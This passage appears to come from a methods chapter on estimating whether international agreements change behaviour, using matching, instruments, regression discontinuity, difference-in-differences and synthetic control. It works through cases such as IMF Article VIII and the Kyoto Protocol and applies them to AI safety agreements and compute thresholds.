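Matching assumes that countries with the same measured characteristics do not differ in any other way that affects both signing and restricting. It does not require unmeasured motives to follow a bell curve. Suppose two governments have identical records for four years. In the fifth, one appoints a finance minister who wants an open economy, abolishes the restrictions and signs Article VIII. A matching estimate would count the end of the restrictions as an effect of the agreement, when it was the result of the minister's decision.

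This is a realistic worry. In one of the matched datasets, 66 per cent of signatories were still restricting payments the year before they signed, and the IMF generally did not let countries sign while doing so. Some of them probably removed restrictions as a condition of joining. Four years of earlier data cannot show whether they did so to join or had already decided to. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged that matching assumes unmeasured differences do not matter, and they recommended studying the paired countries closely to find what the data had missed.

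### A third attempt

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018), Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues used the selection model again, but without assuming that the unmeasured factors follow a bell curve. They tried 153 combinations of statistical assumptions about these factors and kept the one that fitted the data best.

They first tested the method on simulated data with a hidden confounder, where they knew the true effect. Estimates from matching were off by 41 to 145 per cent, those from a conventional selection model by 2 to 14 per cent, and those from their own method by at most 7 per cent. However, the simulated data included a variable that affected the outcome only through its effect on joining. Selection models need such a variable, and real data may not contain one.

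For Article VIII, they estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points among signatories. The effect lasted at least a decade. Among non-signatories, they estimated that signing would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points. They took this difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. If they are right, both sides of the earlier debate were partly right.

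Braumoeller and colleagues reached these figures by assuming that other countries' acceptance of Article VIII, regionally and worldwide, affects a country's restrictions only by making it more likely to sign. They considered this clearly true. But Simmons had argued that governments compete with their neighbours for trade and investment, and that investors tolerate restrictions when similar countries have them too. If she is right, a country surrounded by open economies may remove its restrictions without signing.

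Allowing for unmeasured motives barely changed their result for signatories, which rose from 5.7 points to 5.9. The gap between 5.9 and 24.2 must therefore come mostly from other choices, such as which countries and years to compare.

| Study | Method | Reduction in the chance of restrictions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | None | 50 points | Signatories and non-signatories would otherwise behave alike |
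| Simmons | Regression | Up to 27 points | The measured conditions include every confounder |
| von Stein | Selection model | 13 points at first, then almost none | Unmeasured factors follow a bell curve, and some variable affects only signing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 24.2 points in the year after signing | Matched countries have no other relevant differences |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Flexible selection model | 5.9 points on average for signatories | Acceptance elsewhere matters only through signing |

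These estimates cover different countries and years, so they are not strictly comparable, but all are far below the raw gap. Article VIII seems likely to have had some effect, at least soon after countries had removed their restrictions, though the size of that effect is much less certain. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren later used changes of government as another test of whether the commitment holds.

### Reading preferences from a treaty record

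Capital controls and WTO membership are rough signs of political will, and they would help little in studying a treaty on torture. Yonatan Lupu proposed a more general measure in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013). He used each state's record of joining treaties to estimate which kinds it tends to favour.

The idea comes from research on legislatures, in which political scientists place legislators on a scale so that those who vote alike are close together, then use the scale to predict how each will vote on a new bill. Lupu treated joining a treaty like a vote in favour. He used each state's position on the scale to predict its chance of joining a particular human rights treaty, and matched joiners with non-joiners that had a similar predicted chance.

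He applied this to three United Nations treaties. He found that ratifying the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but found no clear improvement from the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This contrast makes it harder to attribute the positive result to a general trend among states that like joining treaties. But a treaty record mostly reflects lasting preferences, so a government that ratifies because it expects a wave of arrests could have the same record as one that doesn't.

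Matthew Fuhrmann and Lupu used a similar approach for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Sceptics had argued that members don't build weapons because the states that join have no nuclear ambitions in the first place. After adjusting for states' treaty preferences, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for AI agreements, since a nuclear weapons programme, like a powerful AI model, can bring a large strategic advantage. But a state's treaty record might not reveal a secret wish to keep the nuclear option open, and few states have ever pursued the bomb, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the result.

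### Testing for effects that cannot exist

One way to check whether adjustment has worked is to look for an effect where there can't be one. Braumoeller and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which Alan Gerber and Donald Green tested ways of encouraging 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to vote in 1998. Gerber and Green concluded that telephone calls did not raise turnout. Kosuke Imai noticed departures from the planned random assignment, corrected for them by matching, and concluded that calls raised turnout by five percentage points.

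Gerber and Green then used Imai's matching method to compare people the campaign had meant to call but never reached with people it had never meant to call. Nobody in either group had received a call, so the true effect was zero. Yet the matched groups showed a statistically significant difference in turnout of 5.6 per cent, about as large as the effect Imai had reported, because the matching had left important differences between them.

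A *placebo outcome* works in the same way. Researchers choose an outcome that the suspected confounder could have changed but the agreement could not, and run the same analysis on it. If they find an effect, the adjustment has failed. For the Paris Declaration, they might use how well companies handled billing complaints. If signatories did better on this even after adjustment, general conscientiousness could also explain why they test their models more carefully. Finding no effect would be reassuring only if conscientious companies do handle billing complaints better.

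Stephen Chaudoin, Jude Hays and Raymond Hicks ran a large version of this test in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (2018). They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies and added WTO membership to analyses of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with the WTO. If adjustment had worked, about 5 per cent of the results should have been statistically significant by chance, but 34 per cent were. They found similarly high rates for the convention on trade in endangered species. A significant result from a study of this kind is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, unless the study also includes a placebo test.

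### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* starts from the assumption that researchers have missed a confounder, and asks how strong it would have to be to account for the result. In the simplest case, the bias it causes is

bias = (share of joiners with the hidden factor − share of matched outsiders with it) × effect of the factor on the outcome

Simmons and Hopkins estimated an effect of 24.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that begins at 3.9. If half the signatories had a reforming finance minister, compared with a tenth of the matched non-signatories, the difference would be 40 percentage points. For these ministers to account for the whole effect, each would have to reduce the chance of restrictions by about 60 points (24.2 divided by 0.4), which seems implausibly large. But to make the result compatible with no effect, each would need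 to reduce the chance by only about 10 points (3.9 divided by 0.4), which is easy to believe.

Researchers can judge such numbers by comparing them with factors they have measured. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks recommend using theory to choose the comparison, because comparing a hidden confounder with a trivial variable reveals little. One benchmark comes from von Stein, who found that countries close to signing were 18 points less likely to restrict payments than others in similar economic conditions. Subtracting 18 from Simmons and Hopkins's estimate of 24.2 would leave about 6, but this overcorrects because they had already matched countries on four years of restrictions. Still, von Stein's finding suggests that a hidden confounder could plausibly account for a large part of their estimate.

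### Too few AI developers

A matching study of AI developers would need to measure how cooperative each was before it joined. One measure is whether a company had already published a safety framework. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, which asked developers to publish one. It may have done so because the agreement was coming, in which case adjusting for the framework as a sign of prior cooperativeness would remove part of the agreement's effect from the estimate. But Google DeepMind may have long planned the framework, and a study that ignored it could then wrongly credit the agreement. Von Stein faced the same ambiguity with countries about to sign Article VIII.

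Another measure is membership of an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on frontier model safety. Meta joined the following year. Three of these five companies are on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, so membership does little to explain who signed. The share of staff who work on safety might be more informative, but companies rarely publish it and would count different jobs as safety work. Lupu's approach would need a long record of decisions to join or stay out, but developers have had only a handful of international agreements to consider.

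Even with perfect measures, there are too few companies to match well. Simmons and Hopkins had about 25 possible comparisons for every signatory and still failed to match roughly a third of the signatories. Suppose researchers had 20 developers, nine of which had joined, and recorded three yes-or-no facts about each. Those facts can combine in eight ways, so each combination would have two or three companies on average, and some would contain only joiners or only outsiders. Matching on fewer facts would produce more pairs, but the paired companies would be less alike. It is also hard to find an outsider that resembles Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, or Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

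The estimate would also be very imprecise. With about 45 pairs, Simmons and Hopkins had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with nine pairs it would be about 45 points. An agreement that made its members 24 points less likely to skip a safety test would be statistically indistinguishable from one that did nothing. Following the same companies for more years would help only a little, because there would still be only nine decisions to join.

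Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all made the Seoul commitments, so researchers would have almost no leading Western developers left to use as comparisons. Matching is more promising for the Council of Europe's convention, which many more states could join. But few of those states are home to a developer of frontier models, so it would be much easier to study whether the convention changed national laws than whether it changed how anyone builds AI.

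## Can a natural experiment or an instrument replace random assignment?

Assigning states to an agreement by lottery would remove selection bias, but no government would accept that. Sometimes, though, an event outside a government's control makes it more or less likely to join for reasons unrelated to how carefully it behaves. Such an event is a *natural experiment*, and a variable that records which governments experienced it can serve as an *instrument*.

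### Dividing one difference by another

Suppose a United Nations agency can afford to help half the world's governments with the legal work of ratifying an AI treaty, and chooses them at random. Among governments without help, 40 per cent join, and the whole group averages 50 on a 100-point safety scale. Among governments with help, 60 per cent join, and the whole group averages 52.

The help raised the average by 2 points, but it changed the decisions of only a fifth of the governments. If the others behaved as they would have anyway, the whole improvement came from that fifth:

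effect of joining = difference in average score / difference in share joining = (52 − 50) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 10

The averages cover every government in each group, including those that did not join. Comparing only the joiners would reintroduce selection bias. The calculation is right if four conditions hold.

1. The nudge shifts joining.
2. It is as good as random, so governments that receive it do not otherwise differ from those that don't.
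3. It affects conduct only through joining. If the agency's lawyers also taught regulators how to test models, scores could rise in countries that never joined.
4. It pushes nobody away from joining.

Researchers can check only the first condition directly, and a nudge that barely satisfies it can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the lawyers' teaching adds 1 point to the average by itself. If the nudge raises joining by 20 percentage points, this inflates the estimate by 5 points (1 divided by 0.2). If the nudge raises joining by only 5 percentage points, the estimate is 20 points too high. A small shift in joining magnifies chance errors in the same way. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts joining, should be above 10.

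In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) examined 114 articles from three leading journals and could reproduce a main result from 67 of them, covering 70 research designs. The instrumental-variable estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 designs, and at least five times larger in 24. This is odd, because researchers usually turn to instruments when they suspect that the ordinary estimate is too large.

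The gap was widest where the instruments were weakest, but this pattern almost disappeared in studies whose instrument came from a randomised experiment. Lal and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the other instruments were not random or affected the outcome directly. In 42 of the 70 designs, researchers had justified the instrument with theory or knowledge of the subject, often using weather, geography or history. Such arguments can be right, but the record suggests that researchers accept their own too readily.

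### Whose decision changed?

In the invented example, the 10-point effect applies only to governments whose decision the help changed. These were probably governments that wanted to join but lacked lawyers. The 40 per cent that would have joined anyway may have changed nothing after joining. If so, the average effect on joiners in the group with help is only 3.3 points, because a third of them improved by 10 points and the rest by zero. The calculation also gives no estimate for governments that stayed out despite the help.

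The fourth condition matters because the estimate subtracts the effect of joining on governments that the nudge puts off. Suppose the help draws in 30 per cent of governments and puts off another 10 per cent, which resent foreign lawyers. The share joining rises by 20 percentage points. If joining improves the first group's scores by 10 points and would have improved the second group's by 40, the average score falls by 1 point (0.3 × 10 minus 0.1 × 40). Dividing that fall by the 20-percentage-point rise in joining (−1 / 0.2) gives an estimated effect of minus 5 points, although joining helps every government whose decision the nudge changed.

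Governments are also rarely certain to join or stay out. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) shows that when a nudge only changes the odds of joining, the ratio is an average effect in which each actor counts in proportion to how much its chance of joining changed. If help raises one government's chance from 20 to 50 per cent and another's from 70 to 75, the first counts six times as much. Two valid instruments for the same treaty can therefore produce different estimates, because they change different governments' chances of joining.

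### The criminal court and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first multilateral attempt to cap carbon emissions. It set targets for industrialised countries and exempted emerging and developing ones. Most countries with targets ratified it in 2002 or 2003, but the United States never did. The protocol came into force in 2005, and a 2012 amendment extended it to 2020, according to a timeline by Felbermayr (2018).

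As with the Helsinki Protocol, governments that expected their emissions to fall anyway could join the Kyoto Protocol with little extra effort. To address this, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) used membership of the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an instrument. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, so joining it should have no direct effect on how much coal a country burns. But membership helps predict which countries accepted Kyoto targets. A companion paper, *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), explains that both treaties raised worries about national sovereignty.

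The 2011 manuscript of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* covers 40 countries that produce about 80 per cent of the world's emissions, and counts 27 of them as having accepted targets. Aichele and Felbermayr compared each country's average domestic emissions and carbon footprint in 1997–2000 with its averages in 2004–2007. The carbon footprint covers the emissions caused by everything a country's residents consume or invest in, wherever it was made. As instruments, they used ICC membership, the membership of other countries (with large and nearby ones counting most), and the country's own earlier population growth.

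Emissions per person grew by 4 per cent in countries with targets and by 20 per cent in the rest. The table below shows how far this 16-point gap shrinks under different methods. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | Domestic emissions | Carbon footprint | Net imported emissions, relative to domestic | Strength of instruments (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
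| Raw comparison | −16% | −8% | +9 points | – |
| Regression | −8% | (0%) | +9 points | – |
| All three instruments | −7% | (+6%) | +14 points | 34 |
| ICC instruments only | −14% | (+2%) | +21 points | 4 |
| Population growth only | (−6%) | (+6%) | +13 points | 96 |
| All three, without ex-communist countries | (+1%) | +12% | +13 points | 14 |

Aichele and Felbermayr use all three instruments in their preferred estimates. They conclude that the targets reduced emissions at home by about 7 per cent but left carbon footprints unchanged, because countries imported more goods whose production emitted carbon elsewhere. This leakage is a spillover onto countries without targets.

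ICC membership is a sign that a government likes international cooperation, and such a government may also like climate policy. Membership does not itself lead a country to ratify Kyoto. Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, for example, took office in 1998, began raising fuel taxes the next year, and went on to ratify both treaties. With ICC membership as the instrument, the effect of such governments' fuel taxes will be counted as an effect of Kyoto. Because the study compares changes within countries, constant preferences do not bias the estimate, but changes in preferences still can. Aichele and Felbermayr also adjusted for the number of other environmental agreements a country had ratified, but that number barely changed over the period, so the adjustment would miss most changes in preferences.

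The main estimate also depends mostly on population growth rather than on the ICC. With the ICC instruments alone, the F-statistic drops to 4, well below the rule of thumb, and the estimated fall in emissions doubles. The 13 countries counted as having no target were the United States, Australia and 11 countries, such as India, Brazil and Mexico, that had no target under the protocol. Population growth therefore mainly separates countries at different stages of development. Their emissions would probably have grown at different rates without Kyoto, even after adjusting for national income.

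Aichele and Felbermayr report that their instruments pass a standard test of whether different instruments give compatible answers. But instruments that share a fault can also pass this test. Lal and colleagues add that the test often fails to detect problems, particularly in small samples, and Aichele and Felbermayr's study has 40 countries.

The last row of the table casts the most doubt on the claim about emissions, because the reduction disappears without the eight ex-communist countries. Aichele and Felbermayr argue that the closure of old communist-era industry had mostly ended by 1995, and their result holds when they drop only Germany, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Still, an effect that depends on so few countries, in a region undergoing such unusual economic change, is weak evidence about treaties in general.

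The increase in imported emissions is steadier, ranging from 9 to 21 points, but it may reflect China's growing exports rather than Kyoto. China joined the World Trade Organization just as most countries were ratifying Kyoto, and almost all the rich countries that then bought more Chinese goods had targets. Aichele and Felbermayr reran the analysis without China and still found an increase of 13 points. That test does not rule out the export explanation, because it removes China only as a comparison country and still counts Chinese goods in the other countries' imports.

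Using instruments also barely changed the estimate for emissions, from 8 per cent to 7. Either there was little selection left after the regression, or the instruments failed to remove it, and the estimates can't show which. (Others have studied Kyoto with synthetic controls, which don't need an instrument.)

### Taking turns in Brussels

A more convincing instrument comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. The presidency of the Council passes to a different country every six months. Marinov and Carnegie (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights and Democracy Promotion*, found that a country receives considerably more EU aid if its former colonial ruler holds the presidency while the Council is making the budget. They used this variation to estimate how aid affects democracy and human rights. Comparing countries that get more aid with those that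 get less would be misleading, because donors give aid to some governments to reward good behaviour and to others because conditions there are bad.

*Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (Iannantuoni, 2021), a preliminary paper, explains the design and repeats the analysis. The study covers budgets made from 1986 to 2005. The Council settles aid spending between July and December, and the Commission pays it out the following year. Treaties and official decisions fix the order of presidencies well in advance. The order was at first alphabetical, by each country's name in its own language. Britain held the autumn presidency in 1992 and Belgium in 1993, and neither Kenya's government nor Rwanda's had any influence over that.

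In Iannantuoni's replication, former colonies received about 16 per cent more aid after their former ruler held the presidency in autumn. She also tested presidencies held from January to June, when the holder has little influence over the budget, and found no effect. This is a good placebo test, because a former ruler's goodwill or diplomatic attention should be about the same in either half of the year. The third condition also looks reasonable, since holding the presidency gives a government few other ways to change how its former colonies treat their citizens.

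The instrument's strength is less reassuring, because Iannantuoni's estimate and its margin of error imply an F-statistic of only about 6.5, though she calculated that margin differently from the original study. The increase in aid is also not widespread. Year by year, only the two French presidencies clearly favoured France's former colonies. Of 109 former colonies, 49 received less aid after their former ruler's presidency than at other times. This also casts some doubt on the fourth condition, although many of those 49 differences could be due to chance.

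The extra aid improved human rights on one common index. Iannantuoni's figures imply that a 16 per cent increase in aid raised a country's score by about 0.3 points on the index's 0 to 14 scale. She found no significant effect on a standard measure of democracy, or on a newer human rights measure that allows for monitors becoming stricter over time. The benefits were short-lived once the extra aid ended, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, posted by the development economist Chris Blattman.

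The evidence that aid works is mixed, but the rotation is a much better source of variation than ICC membership, which is influenced by a government's own attitudes. Nobody's attitude to human rights in Kenya influences when Britain's turn comes. However, the study is about aid, and no country in it joined or left an agreement because of the rotation. To use the same idea for treaties, researchers would need a schedule or rule that changes who joins.

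### Candidates for AI agreements

The assessments that follow apply the four conditions to AI agreements. They are original analysis, not findings from published studies.

**Summit hosting.** A government that hosts a summit will almost certainly sign the resulting text, so hosting affects whether it joins. But governments volunteer to host. Britain's prime minister had taken up the risks of frontier AI as a cause when the country offered to host the first of the current series of AI summits, held in November 2023. At the same time, he set up a government institute to test models. His interest could explain the summit, the signature and the testing, which would violate the second condition. A government may also prepare to host by hiring experts and writing policy, which would violate the third.

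The G7 presidency is closer to the EU design because it rotates among members in a fixed order. Japan used its turn in 2023 to start work on a code of conduct for AI developers. But all seven members endorsed the code, so the rotation did not affect who joined. At best, it could help researchers study the effect of having an agreement at all, with only one observation a year.

Council of Europe membership is a possible instrument because it probably makes a state more likely to sign the organisation's AI convention, and nearly all of the 46 members joined before anyone was negotiating about AI. But members also differ from other states in many ways that affect how they regulate technology. They answer to the European Court of Human Rights, and 27 of them belong to the EU and must apply its AI Act. Leaving out the EU countries would help, but several of the remaining 19 are trying to join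 the EU and are copying its laws. A comparison of members with non-members would therefore mix any effect of the convention with the effects of these other differences.

States that have ratified many treaties are more likely to ratify another, so a state's treaty record would be a strong instrument for joining an AI agreement. But it has the same weakness as ICC membership. Lupu matched states on their treaty records because he thought the records revealed preferences that also affect conduct. Researchers who used the same records as an instrument would have to assume that those preferences affect conduct only through joining. The two assumptions contradict each other, and Lupu's is far more plausible.

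Ratification rules are a possible instrument because they are much older than AI and make ratification slower or less likely in some countries than in others. The United States Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, while a British government can ratify after 21 sitting days unless Parliament objects. But countries where many people can block a treaty often make it hard to pass ordinary laws too, so they may regulate AI developers more slowly whether or not they ratify.

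Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring how much harder it is to ratify a treaty than to pass a law in the same country. A government that needs a simple majority for a law and two thirds for a treaty could regulate AI at home but be unable to ratify. This seems the best of the five candidates. It would work only for binding treaties such as the Council of Europe's convention, because nobody has to ratify the Paris Declaration. It would also miss anything a government did between signing and ratifying, which von Stein's findings on the IMF suggest could be a large part of the change.

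**Elections between signing and ratifying.** Sometimes a government signs a treaty, then loses an election over prices or a scandal, and its successor does not ratify. The United States signed the convention two months before the governing party lost an election. The election result had little to do with AI, so the second condition might roughly hold, especially if researchers compare only very close elections. But a new government changes many policies at once. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. If American developers then became less careful, the failure to ratify would be an unlikely explanation.

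A narrower version avoids this by studying only elections that the government wins. The campaign interrupts parliament's work and can delay ratification by a few months, while policy stays much the same. Researchers could then compare countries that happened to have an election scheduled soon after signing with countries that did not, which would come close to a fair test. But because the delay is short, they could detect an effect on safety only if it appeared very quickly.

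All five candidates concern states. Instruments for companies are even harder to find, because companies have no ratification procedures or elections and their reasons for signing are mostly private.

### Just above and just below the line

Some laws contain a natural experiment of their own because they impose duties only above a numerical threshold. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. Lal and colleagues mention a study of a Swedish reform that required municipalities above a certain population to adopt forms of direct democracy. A town slightly over the limit should closely resemble a town slightly under it, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the reform:

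effect at the threshold = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

AI laws in the EU and California base developers' duties partly on how much computing was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves some duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

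A comparison at these thresholds would measure the effect of a legal duty, not of joining an international agreement. It would still be useful, since treaties can work through such duties. A future agreement could also set its own threshold.

The EU's threshold does not fully determine which models have the duties. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the duties on a model below it. Crossing the threshold therefore only makes the duties more likely, so researchers would divide the jump in safety scores by the jump in the share of models that have the duties, as with any other instrument. If 10 per cent of models just below the threshold and 90 per cent of those just above it had the duties, a 4-point jump in safety scores would imply an effect of 5 points (4 divided by 0.8).

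Too few models are close to the EU's line for this to work well. If 100 models had training runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²³ and 10²⁷ operations, only about four would be within 20 per cent of the line. The same company may have built two of those four, and if it adopts a safety framework for one, it will probably apply it to the other. Researchers could include models further from the line, but a model trained with ten times as much computing as another is likely to be more capable and more dangerous, and to have a richer developer, so the comparison would have the same problem as any other comparison of unlike companies.

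Developers can also choose whether a model falls above or below the threshold. A company plans how much computing a training run will use and can stop just short of 10²⁵, whereas a town can't easily avoid having one more resident. If the companies that stop short are those most reluctant to test their models, then models just above the threshold will look safer even if the law has no effect. Researchers usually check for this by looking for an unusual number of cases just below the threshold, but four models are too few to distinguish such a cluster from chance.

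Avoiding the threshold may itself be an effect of the law. A developer that trains a smaller model to escape the duties may have made its model less dangerous, but the comparison would count that model as unaffected by the law.

California's revenue threshold is harder to manipulate, because few companies would give up millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a document. But very few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, and in a given year there may be none with revenue near $500 million.

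## What can be read from changes before and after joining?

Even when nothing like a lottery decides who joins, researchers often have a record of how each actor behaved beforehand. This helps because many differences between joiners and outsiders, such as wealth or a cautious company culture, change slowly. If such a difference affected conduct equally before and after joining, it can't explain a growing gap in conduct between the two groups.

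### Subtracting twice

The invented example of safety scores simply stipulated that joiners, who scored 70, would have scored 62 without the agreement. Suppose researchers know instead that the joiners scored 62 in the year before they joined. The rise of 8 points is the agreement's effect only if nothing else would have changed their scores. But if non-joiners rose from 35 to 40 over the same period, perhaps because better testing tools became available, joiners would probably have improved somewhat too. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the outsiders' change from the joiners':

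estimate = (70 − 62) − (40 − 35) = 3

Put another way, the gap between the groups was 27 points before joining and 30 afterwards. The earlier gap is all selection bias, provided nobody had yet changed anything because of the agreement. Subtracting it from the later gap leaves the effect on joiners if selection bias stayed the same size. This is the *parallel-trends assumption*: without the agreement, joiners would have changed by as much as outsiders did. If they wouldn't have, then

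bias = joiners' change without the agreement − outsiders' change

The estimate is correct only if joiners would have reached 67 on their own. If they would have reached 70, the true effect is zero and the estimate is 3 points too high.

The assumption that joiners would otherwise have risen by as much as outsiders also depends on whether the rise is measured in points or percentages. The outsiders' rise from 35 to 40 is 5 points, or about 14 per cent. If joiners would have risen by the same percentage without the agreement, they would have reached almost 71, which would mean the agreement made them slightly less safe. Because the 100-point scale is arbitrary, the data can't show which measure is right.

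Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the agreement. Countries with and without Kyoto Protocol targets did not. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, plotted carbon dioxide emissions from 1980 to 2010. Emissions were fairly stable in countries with targets and grew considerably in those without, and the trends already differed before governments adopted the protocol in 1997. Difference-in-differences would count the continuation of that divergence as an effect of Kyoto. Almer and Winkler think this helps explain why several earlier studies, including Aichele and Felbermayr's, found that the targets cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent.

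### Joining at different times, and for recent reasons

The effect is harder to calculate when actors join in different years. Suppose one developer joins in 2027, and the agreement raises its score by 4 points that year and another 4 the next. A second developer joins in 2028 and gains 4 points that year because of the agreement. A standard regression that pools all the years will partly use the first developer as a comparison for the second, because the first one's membership didn't change in 2028. Both gained 4 points in 2028, so this comparison gives an effect of zero even though the agreement helped both. If the first developer had gained 6 points in 2028, the second would appear to have lost 2 by joining.

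The remedy is to compare joiners only with actors that have not yet joined. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) did this for the Kyoto Protocol, which countries ratified between 1998 and 2013. They used the years before ratification to estimate how emissions vary with income and population, then predicted what each country would have emitted without ratifying. After ratification, emissions were on average about 9 per cent lower than predicted.

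They interpret this as the effect of promising to cut emissions. But they counted every country that ratified, and most of these, including China and Fiji, had no target. The result may reflect some other difference between early and late ratifiers. As more countries ratified, the comparison group also shrank to those slowest to ratify.

Actors may also change before they join because they expect to join, as some countries may have done before accepting the IMF's rule on payments. If the joiners in the example rose from 58 to 62 in the last year before joining because the agreement was coming, a comparison that starts at 62 misses 4 points of the agreement's effect. Starting a year earlier includes those points, but also any improvement that year unrelated to the agreement.

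Nguyen and colleagues tested for anticipation by pretending that each country had ratified three years earlier than it did. They found no significant effect in the second and third years before ratification. Almer and Winkler, who used a different method, tried three starting dates: the protocol's adoption in 1997, each country's ratification, and the end of 2004, just before the protocol came into force. The last date is plausible because, after the United States withdrew its support in 2001, governments may not have wanted to spend money on a treaty that might never take effect. All three dates led to much the same conclusions.

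Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when actors join because of their recent behaviour. Labour economists know this problem from job-training programmes, where workers often enrol after their earnings have dipped. Many would have recovered without training, so the programme looks more effective than it is. Similarly, an AI company that signs a safety declaration after an embarrassing year may have improved without signing.

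Comparing a company that joined with one that scored equally badly the year before may not help, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*. Suppose two companies both score 54. One usually scores 62 and has had a bad year, while the other always scores 54. If the usually careful company is more likely to join, it will return to 62 while the other stays at 54, and the agreement will appear to have added 8 points even if it had no effect. Zhang proposes matching on a long history as well as the latest result, because lasting traits affect the whole history, while the effects of one bad year fade. When Zhang applied this method to American family planning programmes, which were more likely to start in counties with high recent birth rates, the estimated fall in births was larger than with difference-in-differences, so the bias can make an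 effect look smaller as well as larger.

### Building a comparison for one country

When the groups' trends differ, researchers can look for a combination of outsiders whose past trend matches a joiner's. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced this method, called *synthetic control*, in a 2003 study of what conflict had cost the Basque Country. Almer and Winkler applied it to 15 Western countries with Kyoto targets, and their analysis of Canada shows how it works.

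1. **Choose the comparison pool.** The pool should contain outsiders that resemble Canada and that the agreement did not affect. Almer and Winkler used two. One consisted of 37 middle- and high-income countries without binding targets, including the United States. The protocol may have affected some of these, because countries with targets could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. The other pool consisted of American states, which are richer and took no part in that scheme.

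2. **Find the weights.** A computer searches for the mixture that best reproduces Canada's emissions, economic growth and other characteristics before it ratified in 2002. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one. The best mixture of countries was about 65 per cent United States and 25 per cent Malta, with most of the rest unlisted or very small. The best mixture of states was 73 per cent Nevada, 17 per cent District of Columbia and 10 per cent Delaware. Almer and Winkler scaled each place's emissions to its own level in the starting year, so they were matching growth and not size.

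3. **Check the fit before joining.** Both synthetic Canadas typically missed the real one by about 4.5 per cent of its emissions in the starting year. Other countries were harder to match. For Sweden, the mixture of countries missed by 19 per cent, which makes its later path a poor guide to what Sweden would have done.

4. **Measure the gap after joining.** With weights w for each outsider,

   effect in a given year = Canada's emissions − (w₁ × first outsider's emissions + w₂ × second outsider's emissions + …)

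Canada's emissions stayed within 3 per cent of the mixture of countries and ranged from 5 per cent below to 13 per cent above the mixture of states.

5. **Repeat the analysis on outsiders.** Almer and Winkler pretended that each member of the pool had joined, and kept the 19 with the best fit beforehand. For each, they divided the later gap by the earlier misfit. None of these places had joined, so their ratios show how large a gap can arise by chance or from a bad match. Canada's result would count as significant only if its ratio were the largest of the 20, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, if joining does nothing. In no year was it the largest.

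Isaksen (2018) notes that the method needs a large pool of outsiders and a long record from before the agreement. It also needs some outsiders that score higher than the joiner and some that score lower. An average with positive weights can't be higher than the highest score in it, so if a developer scored 62 before joining and no outsider scored above 50, no weighted average of outsiders will match it.

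### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

When Almer and Winkler built each country's synthetic version from other countries, they found no statistically significant reduction in emissions in any of the 15 countries. When they used American states instead, they found one significant reduction, of 12 per cent in Belgium in 2005, and 26 yearly results in which a country emitted significantly more than its synthetic version. In the published study, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), they again report very little evidence that the targets reduced emissions.

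Some of their estimates are hard to believe. By 2010, France emitted 55 per cent more than a mixture that was 60 per cent Singapore, and Norway emitted 77 per cent more than a mixture of Nevada and Delaware. Kyoto surely didn't raise emissions by that much, so these mixtures must have stopped resembling the countries they were meant to match. The estimates that use American states also jump in 2009. France was level with its synthetic version in 2008 and 28 per cent above it a year later. Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands show similar jumps, and all four countries' mixtures were more than half Delaware. The recession after the financial crisis probably cut emissions more in Delaware than in western Europe. Almer and Winkler reran the analysis without Delaware and Nevada and still found no lasting reduction.

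They also tested whether their method could detect a real change. After communism collapsed in 1989, Poland's emissions fell below those of its synthetic version. By 2000 the gap was 42 or 63 per cent of the 1989 level, depending on the pool. This shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it could detect one of 7 per cent in a country whose synthetic version was already off by 10 per cent.

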